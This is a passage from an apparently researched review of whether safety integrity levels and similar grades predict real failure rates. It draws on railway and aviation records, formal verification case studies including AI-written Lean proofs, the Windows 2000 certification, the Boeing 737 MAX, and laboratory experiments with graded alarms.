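Equipment in service accumulates far more hours than any test. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019), a retired engineer, used those hours to compare SIL 4 with experience on the railways. Short counted 410 million hours for four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from giving trains conflicting routes, and another 300 million for train-borne units of the European train control system. No unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling was known to have caused an accident.

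Short then calculated the rate as if one accident had happened, a common convention when the count is zero, and got 1.4 accidents per billion hours. This is an upper limit with only about 63% confidence. The 95% limit would be three times as high.

The SIL 4 target, however, concerns unsafe failures, most of which hurt nobody. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. To estimate how many unsafe failures occur for each accident, Short looked at trains that pass red signals. In Britain, this happened in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year from 1992 to 2001 and led to four accidents over the whole period, or about one for every 500 signals passed. Short allowed for 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident and arrived at a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the band for SIL 2.

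This doesn't show that SIL 4 signalling is only as good as SIL 2. With no accidents to count, the estimate depends mainly on how many operating hours Short could find, and most manufacturers publish no figures. Short guesses that including other interlockings, trackside units and axle counters would lower the estimate to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band. The more serious gap is that railways rarely publish unsafe failures that cause no accident. Short knew of two or three from first-hand accounts. Some of the equipment is also older than the standards its record is supposed to support.

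Even perfect data of this kind would cover only one level. To find out whether the grade predicts failure, researchers would have to compare SIL 4 equipment with SIL 3 or SIL 2 equipment doing similar work. Neither Short nor Bishop makes this comparison.

Aviation provides the nearest thing to a test of whether levels predict failure. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has levels that run downwards from A, which is for software whose failure would be catastrophic. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. Unlike IEC 61508, DO-178C includes an explicit warning that a level does not imply a failure rate. Thomas reports a 2001 analysis of avionics code written to levels A and B under the previous edition of the standard. It found no significant difference between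 the two levels, but the programming language seemed to matter a good deal: C code had one defect in 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for rigorous checking, had one in 250.

Thomas takes this as evidence that higher levels do not reduce defects. But levels A and B are almost the same, at least in the current edition, where they differ by only two objectives. Comparing A with D would be far more informative. About 1% of the defects had safety implications, so the total number of defects is also only a rough guide to danger.

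Aviation software has an excellent overall safety record. Daniels and Tudor write that no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to this standard failed to implement its requirements. This excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong, as in the two 737 MAX crashes. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 post to a system safety mailing list, infers a rate of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the critical computers on aircraft like the Airbus A320, but this estimate could be made only after hundreds of millions of hours in service.

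The standard may not be the reason for this record. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper based on a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway observe that careful developers might both follow standards and write safe software, without one causing the other. They conclude that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, and that nobody has agreed on what "work" means.

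### The dispute over software failure statistics

Some engineers doubt that failure rates make sense for software. The formula for test demands assumes that each run has the same chance of failure, whatever happened before. Daniels and Tudor argue that this is usually false. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so the program succeeds 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. In another example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and fails on the next leap day. They would rely on mathematical proof wherever possible, with testing as a supplement.

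Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the rules of the method they are supposed to refute. A tester must first define a trial, including the program's starting state. If the program resets its memory before each trial, the counter never reaches its limit. The date is an input to the leap-year program, so a test that includes no leap day provides no evidence about leap days. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point and call the omission "a textbook mistake".

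The leap-year example is also less alarming than it looks, because the program's clean record would not have justified much confidence. By the 3/*p* rule, 35,040 failure-free hours would support an upper limit of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, more than eight times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

Ladkin's reply seems right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor have a point about practice. It's hard to list everything in a program's surroundings that might affect it, and a tester who misses something will be confident in a wrong answer. Ladkin agrees that nobody should simply look up a number in the standard's annex and apply it to their own software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had already called the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. IEC has revised it for the third edition, adding explanations and examples.

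Both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate the most extreme targets in advance, but they differ over what to do instead. Daniels and Tudor cite almost 30 years of safe flying as evidence that following the aviation standard is sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, and an incomplete one. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems achieved the target, that the standard was the reason, and how likely the next aircraft is to do the same.

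### Confidence that there are no faults

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini offer another account of what the extra work at higher levels achieves. On their view, it raises the probability that the software contains no faults of the relevant kind. Let *q* be that probability, and let *f* be the chance that the software fails on a given demand if it does have faults. The chance of surviving *n* independent demands is then

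*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)^*n*.

A system's chance of surviving any number of demands is at least the probability that it has no faults. Suppose that probability is 99%, and that the system would fail on one demand in 1,000 if it did have faults. Its chance of failing on the next demand is one in 100,000, and its chance of surviving a million demands is about 99%. A system known to fail on one demand in 100,000 would have the same chance of failing on the next demand, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving a million. Confidence that a system has no faults can therefore support predictions over a whole fleet's lifetime.

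Confidence that the software has no faults isn't enough alone, because the public also needs protection if it does have faults. Rushby and colleagues calculate that when *q*, the probability that the software is fault-free, is above 90%, the predicted chance of operating without failure becomes comfortably higher than *q* once the system has completed more than a tenth of the demands in question without failure. Test flights fall far short of this for an aircraft type that may make 100 million flights. They suggest that regulators in effect approve a small fleet for its first months, and that the record from those months then supports the next, larger period.

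This explains how certification could be rational without a measured failure rate, but it needs a value for *q*. The paper proposes asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail from the corresponding kind of fault, and checking the answers against service records, but it reports no results. The required confidence may also be very high. In a similar proposal, Bishop calculates that after 10,000 hours of testing, a developer would need to be 73% sure that no dangerous faults remain for SIL 1, and 99.97% sure for SIL 4. A *q* of 99% would be enough for SIL 2 but not for SIL 3.

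The requirements are more realistic when two systems are used together. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a conventional channel, which presumably has faults, alongside one so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues state in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that the chance of both failing is at most the first channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. If these are one in 1,000 and 1%, the limit is one in 100,000, at the strict end of SIL 4. About 3,000 demands without a failure could confirm the first figure, but the second remains a judgement.

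### Whether levels help without the numbers

Thomas argues that the industry should abandon SILs because unverifiable targets lead engineers to focus on satisfying the standard instead of making the system safe. Thomas also rejects the assumption that strong methods cost more. Several projects had reduced both defects and costs, so Thomas recommends that developers use the best methods at every level.

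SILs could be useful even if their numbers can't be verified. A level directs effort well if it requires more work where failure would do more harm, and the risk analysis behind it may achieve this even if its target rate is wrong by a factor of 100. Graydon and Holloway also describe ways a standard could work without delivering a known failure rate. It might prevent specific mistakes that caused past accidents, teach good practice, keep out incompetent firms, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. None of these possibilities has much evidence behind it yet.

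The disagreement depends partly on how much money and time a method takes. Thomas is right that there is no reason to reserve a method for SIL 4 if it saves money. But independent review and long test campaigns use up scarce time, so engineers need some rule for rationing them. Redmill takes a middle position, treating the SIL as convenient shorthand that engineers could replace with the required failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns that developers who can measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk if they only do what the standard requires.

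This evidence does not justify reading "SIL 4" as a measured failure rate. A railway running 1,000 signalling computers all year, each with a rate of 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour, would expect one unsafe failure in about 11 years. Taken alone, Short's published data support only an upper limit of about one to nine a year. The true figure may be much lower, but a manager who uses the target to decide that a backup is unnecessary is treating expert opinion as a measurement. Redmill wants suppliers to state how rigorous the development was, who assessed it and how independent they were, what the tests found, and how the product has performed in use. That information would help an overseer considerably more than the level alone.

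### Levels for AI components

Machine learning further weakens the link between methods and failure rates. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that developers determine how a model learns but not what it learns, so careful design is weaker evidence of how the model will behave than it would be for ordinary software. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railway operators do not currently use AI for tasks that need a high SIL, such as detecting obstacles on the track.

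The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts software algorithms into three technology classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands, but to class II only with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it states only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software. ISO/IEC TS 22440 was also unfinished in April 2026, when its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft.

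ISO/PAS 8800, a newer automotive document on AI in road vehicles, assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Without those error rates, engineers have no target to test the component against.

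One way around this is to make the safety argument depend on something simpler. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component with a small monitor that engineers can verify, plus a mechanism that brings the car to a safe state when the monitor detects a failure. In the paper's example, the AI performs a function at level D, the highest automotive grade, while the monitor needs only level B. The design resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pair of channels and has a similar weakness. The monitor helps only with failures it can recognise, and even a high grade wouldn't show how many of the AI's failures those are.

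## Cases in which a grade hid what it did not cover

An overseer can trust an accurate grade too much by applying it to something it never covered. This is well documented for verified software, certified operating systems and the Boeing 737 MAX. Case reports can show that this failure happens and how it works, but not how often, because investigators mostly write up cases that went wrong and nobody counts the labels that worked well for their readers.

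### Bugs around the proved code

Verified software comes with a proof, checked by machine, that the program meets a formal specification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such programs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each one keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which have to stay consistent even when a machine crashes. This is notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs:

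| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the proved part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A test repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the proving program had crashed |
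| The protocol that keeps the servers consistent | 0 | |

The build tool's bug is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the word "proven". IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit proving program with 32-bit libraries, so it failed to start. The build tool stopped reading the output before the crash message and reported that the program being checked had passed. It would have passed any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

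One of the specification bugs is more a disagreement about scope. When a network loses a reply, the client sends its request again, and the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's servers did this correctly, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of consistency didn't include this property, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Their proof was correct, but someone building a payment system on top of it could easily have assumed that it ruled out double payments. Fonseca and colleagues admit they didn't notice the gap at first either.

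Most of the other bugs came from assumptions about the environment in which the proved code ran. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't rule out this crash because it didn't cover how much memory the function would use.

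The three systems were research prototypes, so there is no record of customers losing data because they trusted the label, and they are too few to estimate how many bugs verified software usually has. But the locations of the bugs are useful to an overseer. The code that links the proved part to its surroundings is typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing toolkit that the researchers aimed at the specifications, tools and linking code could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An overseer would know where to test if the verdict "proven" came with its assumptions, but not from the verdict alone.

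### The case in favour of "proven"

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, a result that deserves as much attention as the 16 bugs they did find. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing the two counts directly, because the unverified systems were larger, had many more features and users, and were examined differently.

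Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run, are a fairer comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

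Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. The tests exposed six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in a part that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain caught those errors. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where code is rearranged to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time.

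The same method of attack produced very different results, which is strong evidence that proof prevented errors that testing had failed to remove from ordinary compilers. The evidence is limited because the random programs left out some features, such as text strings and floating-point arithmetic. Ordinary compilers were also improving quickly, and the newest version of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, mistranslated only about 0.0002% of the test programs. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the unverified part, which would have been hard if nobody had tracked where the proof stopped.

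### Machine-written proofs and the meaning of a statement

AI systems now write formal proofs in large numbers, many of them in Lean, a language for stating and proving theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a person doesn't have to read the proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives an example. If an AI system translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number, Lean defaults to whole numbers and discards the remainder, giving "3/2 = 1", which the kernel will accept as proved.

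In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a large share of them with Lean code. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, about 290 theorems came with code, and in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the whole result.

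Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, audited ten projects in a shared effort to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The platform marked five as "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim. The other two proved it only for particular constants. To make such gaps visible, they give each theorem two grades from 0 to 4, one for how complete the proof is and one for how much credit it deserves as a proof of the intended claim. If the intended theorem covers all numbers from zero upwards but the formal version covers only numbers from one upwards, a complete proof of the formal version would get a 3 for completeness and a 0 for credit, a difference that a single grade would hide.

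AI reviewers don't yet remove the need for a human check. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an evaluation in which 17.9% of one model's "formalized" verdicts went to statements weaker than the original. A second model never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that people had formalized correctly. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which three false statements survived repeated rounds of review by an AI system. The system kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger changes to its proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples.

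How much a person must read depends much more on the statement and its definitions than on the length of the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Lean's standard mathematics library (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the new code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. All this took about a day. Using several checkers matters because kernels can have bugs, and Lean's developers had fixed a serious one that July (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

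The classification of finite simple groups also has a formal proof, but it is in some ways harder to certify because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. That argument is reasonable, but much weaker than a kernel check.

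A formal proof may also leave the accompanying written proof unchecked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and show that the two don't correspond. Lean's kernel checks only the Lean version, so anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse a step from it still has to check that step.

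Verified programs written with AI can have bugs in the software their proofs don't cover, the same kind of gap that Fonseca and colleagues found. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a file-compression library whose central theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. In 105 million random tests, the verified code showed no memory errors, but the tests found a bug in the software that runs compiled Lean programs and another in an unverified part of the library that could make the library stop responding.

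### Windows 2000 and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of software and hardware. It originally offered buyers seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs):

| Level | Official description |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
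| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

A higher level means that the examination was more thorough, not that the product resists stronger attacks. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) explains that evaluators judge each product against its own "security target", a document that lists what the product should do and the assumptions about where people will use it. A product whose target sets modest aims and assumes a friendly environment can therefore get a higher level than one designed to withstand spies.

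Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist who designed secure operating systems, examined it in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003). The security target followed a standard template, the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The template covers only casual or accidental attempts to get around the security and explicitly excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. Shapiro took this to mean that nobody should connect such a system to the internet, run email on it or install software from anyone they didn't completely trust.

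Shapiro also argued that EAL4 reflects a lot of paperwork about how the developers worked and almost nothing about the quality of the code. This is somewhat unfair, because EAL4 required the vendor to give the evaluators detailed design documents and part of the source code. But the objection about scope holds either way, because even a perfect examination against that security target would have left out the attacks that most worried Windows users. The Blaster worm, which spread across the internet in August 2003 through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP, did not contradict the certificate.

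From July 2002, a national policy required American government buyers to choose evaluated products when they bought commercial security software for national-security systems, which gave them a particular reason to rely on certificates. Microsoft also publicised the certificate. The certificate's assumptions were public too, so a careful buyer could have found them. The case shows how a buyer could be misled, but it is not known how many buyers found the assumptions, isolated their machines as required, or were misled.

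The US scheme began moving away from numbered levels around 2009. Its managers thought evaluations took too long and cost too much, and that results from different laboratories were hard to compare. Vendors also had too much freedom to choose what the evaluators would examine. The scheme now requires each product to conform to an approved profile for its type, such as firewalls or mobile devices. The profile lists the relevant threats and the tests for each requirement. In 2014, the countries that recognise each other's certificates limited that recognition to EAL2 and below, unless a product followed a jointly written profile. Some European schemes still issue certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards.

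A profile lets a buyer see what the evaluators tested and compare two firewalls, but it gives a vendor less credit for work beyond what it requires. A profile can also be badly chosen. The one used for Windows 2000 was unsuitable for a computer on the internet. Graydon and Kelly reconstructed the reasoning by which a Common Criteria evaluation is supposed to establish adequate security, and identified 121 issues with it, from vague wording to missing evidence that would have raised confidence considerably. The count depends on their judgement and concerns the standard's reasoning, not security failures in certified products.

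### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators grade aircraft system failures by how much harm they could do. A "major" failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. The grade also determines how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce, so a more severe failure mistakenly graded "major" gets a less thorough examination.

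The 737 MAX's MCAS function automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia killed 346 people.

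The rating assumed that pilots would notice the movement at once, pull back on the controls and correct the trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down. If that wasn't enough, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the trim motor. Boeing had tested this with pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On a real flight, that fault also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and can trigger warnings that the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots must then work out which problem to deal with first while MCAS keeps pushing the nose down.

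The NTSB examined both accident flights and the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, whose crew had regained control and landed. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights. The US House transportation committee (2020) later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The same failure could therefore be "major" or "catastrophic" depending on how quickly the pilots reacted.

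The pilots were the last overseers of MCAS, and its rating depended on their performance, but their airline manuals did not describe the system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, accepted the assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. Information about it was scattered across documents and reached separate groups of FAA staff. Few people could therefore see that the rating depended on the pilots' response.

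After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind crews of the existing procedure for a runaway trim motor, and the 737 MAX kept flying. The order again relied on pilots recognising the problem in time. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, four and a half months later.

One aircraft type is too little evidence to tell how many other hazard ratings depend on optimistic assumptions about pilots. The NTSB recommended that the FAA have manufacturers check other airliners for such assumptions and account for every warning that a failure would set off. It also asked for better methods of testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures, so that engineers would no longer have to assume how pilots will react.

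## Laboratory experiments with graded alarms

Researchers who study alarms can compare a graded label with a simpler one by giving people different alarms for the same work. Case reports rarely allow this comparison, because everyone involved saw the same label. A binary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm has three or more states that show how probable it is that something is wrong.

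Participants usually do two tasks at once, since an alarm is most useful to someone who is busy with something else. In a simulator at the Technical University of Berlin, they run part of a chemical plant. In one corner of the screen, they calculate how much of a chemical to order. In another, a container of finished product arrives every few seconds, and a coloured light indicates whether its contents meet the standard. Participants can press a repair button or let the container pass. Each correct order earns 1.5 points and each wrong decision about a container loses 2, so attention to one task can lower the score on the other. Some versions also have a check button, which brings up raw data that show whether the contents meet the standard. In the other versions, participants have to rely on the light alone.

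Researchers score the person and the alarm together. Repairing a faulty container is a hit, letting it pass is a miss, and repairing a sound one is a false alarm, whatever colour the light was. A joint miss can happen because the light stayed green or because it turned red and the person ignored it. Researchers use the joint hit and false-alarm rates to calculate a joint sensitivity, *d′*, in the same way as for Wiczorek and Meyer's students.

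### Why people ignore alarms

Designers tend to set alarms to go off at slight signs of trouble, because a missed event seems worse than a false alarm. When trouble is rare, this makes most alarms false, even if the equipment is good. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, simulated an engine alarm that detected 99% of problems and had a false-alarm rate of only 5%. But the chance of a problem at any given second was one in a hundred, so 82 of every 100 alarms were false. Participants looked into about half of them.

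Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, varying the share of alarms that were true (the alarm's predictive value) from 10% to 90%. Among participants who could not check the alarms, only 8% responded to nearly every alarm when half were true, compared with 90% when nine in ten were true. Access to the raw data greatly reduced the tendency to ignore alarms, even when checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks also made a difference.

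In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed showing people how likely an alarm was to be true. Their participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for a signal, and an automated alert showed how probable the signal was. They concluded that such alerts can help people divide their attention without necessarily increasing the demands on it. The experiment demonstrated the idea, but with only four participants it was too small to test it well.

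### From two levels to three

Bustamante and Bliss had 30 students use both the binary engine alarm and a likelihood version, for half an hour each. The likelihood version marked 16 of the 100 alarms "danger", of which 14 were true, and the other 84 "warning", of which four were true. With the binary alarm, the students looked into 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. With the likelihood alarm, they looked into 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones. The improvement for true alarms was larger when the students had to steer by hand.

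Under the scoring rules, this was a real gain. A student who looked into an alarm and diagnosed it correctly scored three points if it was true and zero if it was false. Ignoring the alarm lost three points if it was true and gained one if it was false. On the engine score alone, looking therefore gave the better expected score whenever the chance of a real problem was above a review threshold of one in seven, or about 14%. The binary alarm was true 18% of the time, so it was always worth looking into, but students did so about half the time. The two grades of the likelihood alarm were true 88% and 5% of the time, clearly above and below the threshold.

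*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, summarises an experiment in which Wiczorek and Manzey made a similar comparison on the Berlin simulator. For every 100 containers, the binary alarm turned red 68 times, and 43% of those alarms were true. The three-level alarm divided the same 68 alerts into 16 red alarms, 88% of them true, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of them true. People with the binary alarm responded to about 70% of its alarms. People with the three-level alarm responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They ignored more alerts in total but made fewer wrong decisions.

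Half of the 60 participants in that experiment had a check button. Those with the binary alarm checked 92% of its alarms. Those with three levels also checked 92% of the yellow warnings, but only 37% of the red alarms, and accepted the rest. Both groups made equally few errors, and the three-level group completed more orders. Less checking with no more errors is one outcome that would count in favour of graded labels. Of the Berlin results, this one is the closest to the situation of an overseer who can check whether a label is right, but only with some effort.

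In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), 60 students regulated water flow and temperature while alarms reported two possible faults. The ordinary two-state alarm was true half the time. The three-state version divided it into "Alarm", true 90% of the time, and "Warning", true 10% of the time. Students scored 0.92 at picking out true alarms for the first fault with three states and 0.47 with two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

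That gap is less impressive than it looks. Half of the two-state alarms were true, and students could not tell which ones before opening the instrument readings, so the two-state group had to score near 0.5. Once students had opened the readings and diagnosed the fault, the scores were 0.97 and 0.92. For the second fault, whose readings were sometimes misleading, they were 0.76 and 0.66.

Ragsdale and colleagues also found a disadvantage of three-state alarms. Students who had one for the first fault often did not check whether that fault had occurred. Ignoring the warning saved them time, but they then lacked information that would have made the second fault easier to interpret.

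### Four levels against a stricter binary alarm

Wiczorek and colleagues then compared alarms with two, three and four levels in 44 students, with no check button. The four-level alarm split the three-level alarm's 52 yellow warnings into 18 amber warnings, half of them true, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of them true. On average, students responded to 38 of the 68 binary alarms. With three levels, they responded to all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 52 yellow warnings. With four, they responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow ones. The four-level group made the fewest wrong decisions and the binary group the most. The graded alarms mainly reduced needless repairs, and the number of faulty containers that students let through did not differ significantly.

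A simpler possible explanation is that students used the four-level alarm as a binary alarm with a stricter threshold, since they treated yellow much like green and amber much like red. If so, a binary alarm with that threshold should do just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison. With 30 faulty containers in every 100, the four alarms worked roughly like this:

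| Alarm | Alerts, and the share that were true | Faulty containers that got a green light |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive binary | 68 red (43%) | 1 |
| Three levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 1 |
| Four levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 1 |
| Strict binary | about 34 red (69%) | about 7 |

The strict binary alarm gave significantly better joint sensitivity and significantly fewer joint misses than every other alarm. The four-level alarm gave significantly better sensitivity than the sensitive binary alarm, but the three-level alarm did not. Performance on the ordering task was about the same in all four groups.

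The strict alarm had the most built-in misses but led to the fewest misses overall, because everyone obeyed it. All the participants who used it had identical numbers of misses and false alarms, as they would if they repaired after every red light and never otherwise. They let through only the seven or so faulty containers that the alarm had missed. The response rates that Wiczorek and colleagues report imply about 14 misses with the sensitive binary alarm, 13 with three levels and 10 with four. Nearly all of those came from alerts that people ignored.

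Participants couldn't see the chemicals, so they had no information beyond the light. Obeying a binary alarm every time would give a joint *d′* of about 1.7, the alarm's own value. With the sensitive binary alarm, people lost much of this sensitivity by responding to some alarms but not to other, identical ones. The higher joint sensitivity with four levels, or with the strict alarm, therefore means that people lost less of the alarm's information, not that they became better at recognising faulty products.

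The strict alarm was better under this experiment's pay rules, but it would not be under all others. The rules penalized a needless repair as heavily as a miss, so repairing made sense only if a container was more likely than not to be faulty. That was true of containers flagged by the strict alarm, 69% of which were faulty, but not of those flagged by the sensitive alarm, at 43%. A participant who cared only about the container task would have done best to ignore the sensitive alarm, making 30 errors per 100 containers instead of the 40 that came from always obeying it. If a miss were penalized ten times as heavily as a needless repair, always obeying the strict alarm would bring a penalty of about 81 units per 100 containers, compared with about 49 for the sensitive one.

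Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers would adopt an alarm that misses more events, since designers could be held responsible for the misses. They recommend four levels as a compromise. They make a partial exception for medicine, where a patient's condition often develops gradually and a strict alarm may go off late rather than not at all.

The results of these two papers are probably not independent, so it is safer to treat them as one experiment with a group added. The alarm settings are the same, and the 44 students in the earlier paper plus a new group of 15 would make exactly the 59 whom Zirk and colleagues analysed.

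### Whether people fold four levels into two

Zirk and colleagues suspect that people simplified the four-level alarm by treating it as if it had only two levels. Of the 14 participants who used it, ten ignored at least 90% of the yellow warnings, and about half responded to at least 90% of the amber ones. If "about half" means seven, between three and seven participants did both, so this simplification was common but far from universal.

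It also doesn't show that participants couldn't cope with four levels. They needed only two, because they had only two possible actions and the penalties never changed. Amber was the only level where they disagreed much, and their choice there didn't affect the expected score, because half the amber warnings were true and both kinds of error carried the same penalty.

The earlier experiment is more informative on this point because its check button gave people a third possible action. They accepted most red alarms and checked nearly all yellow warnings. This suggests that people treat levels as the same when they have no different action to take in response. A direct test would raise the penalty for a miss halfway through the session. Participants who still understood yellow as "18% likely to be faulty" would start responding to it, while those who had come to see it as equivalent to green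 would not.

### Experiments in which extra levels did not help

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe report two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, while a small map in the corner showed nearby aircraft. They had to identify any aircraft that would come within three miles, helped by an alert with either two or three levels. About half of the aircraft were real conflicts.

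The binary alert in the first experiment was right 75% of the time, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Adding a middle level did not make the pilots better at detecting conflicts, and their tracking error rose by about 7%. In the second experiment, the alert had four false alarms for every miss. The middle level again brought no general benefit, and it made pilots less accurate when the tracking was difficult. Sorkin and colleagues had found that likelihood alerts helped the monitoring task when tracking was hard, which is nearly the opposite result. Colcombe reported in a dissertation with four experiments that three-level alerts did not offset the harm a lower threshold did to the pilots' other tasks.

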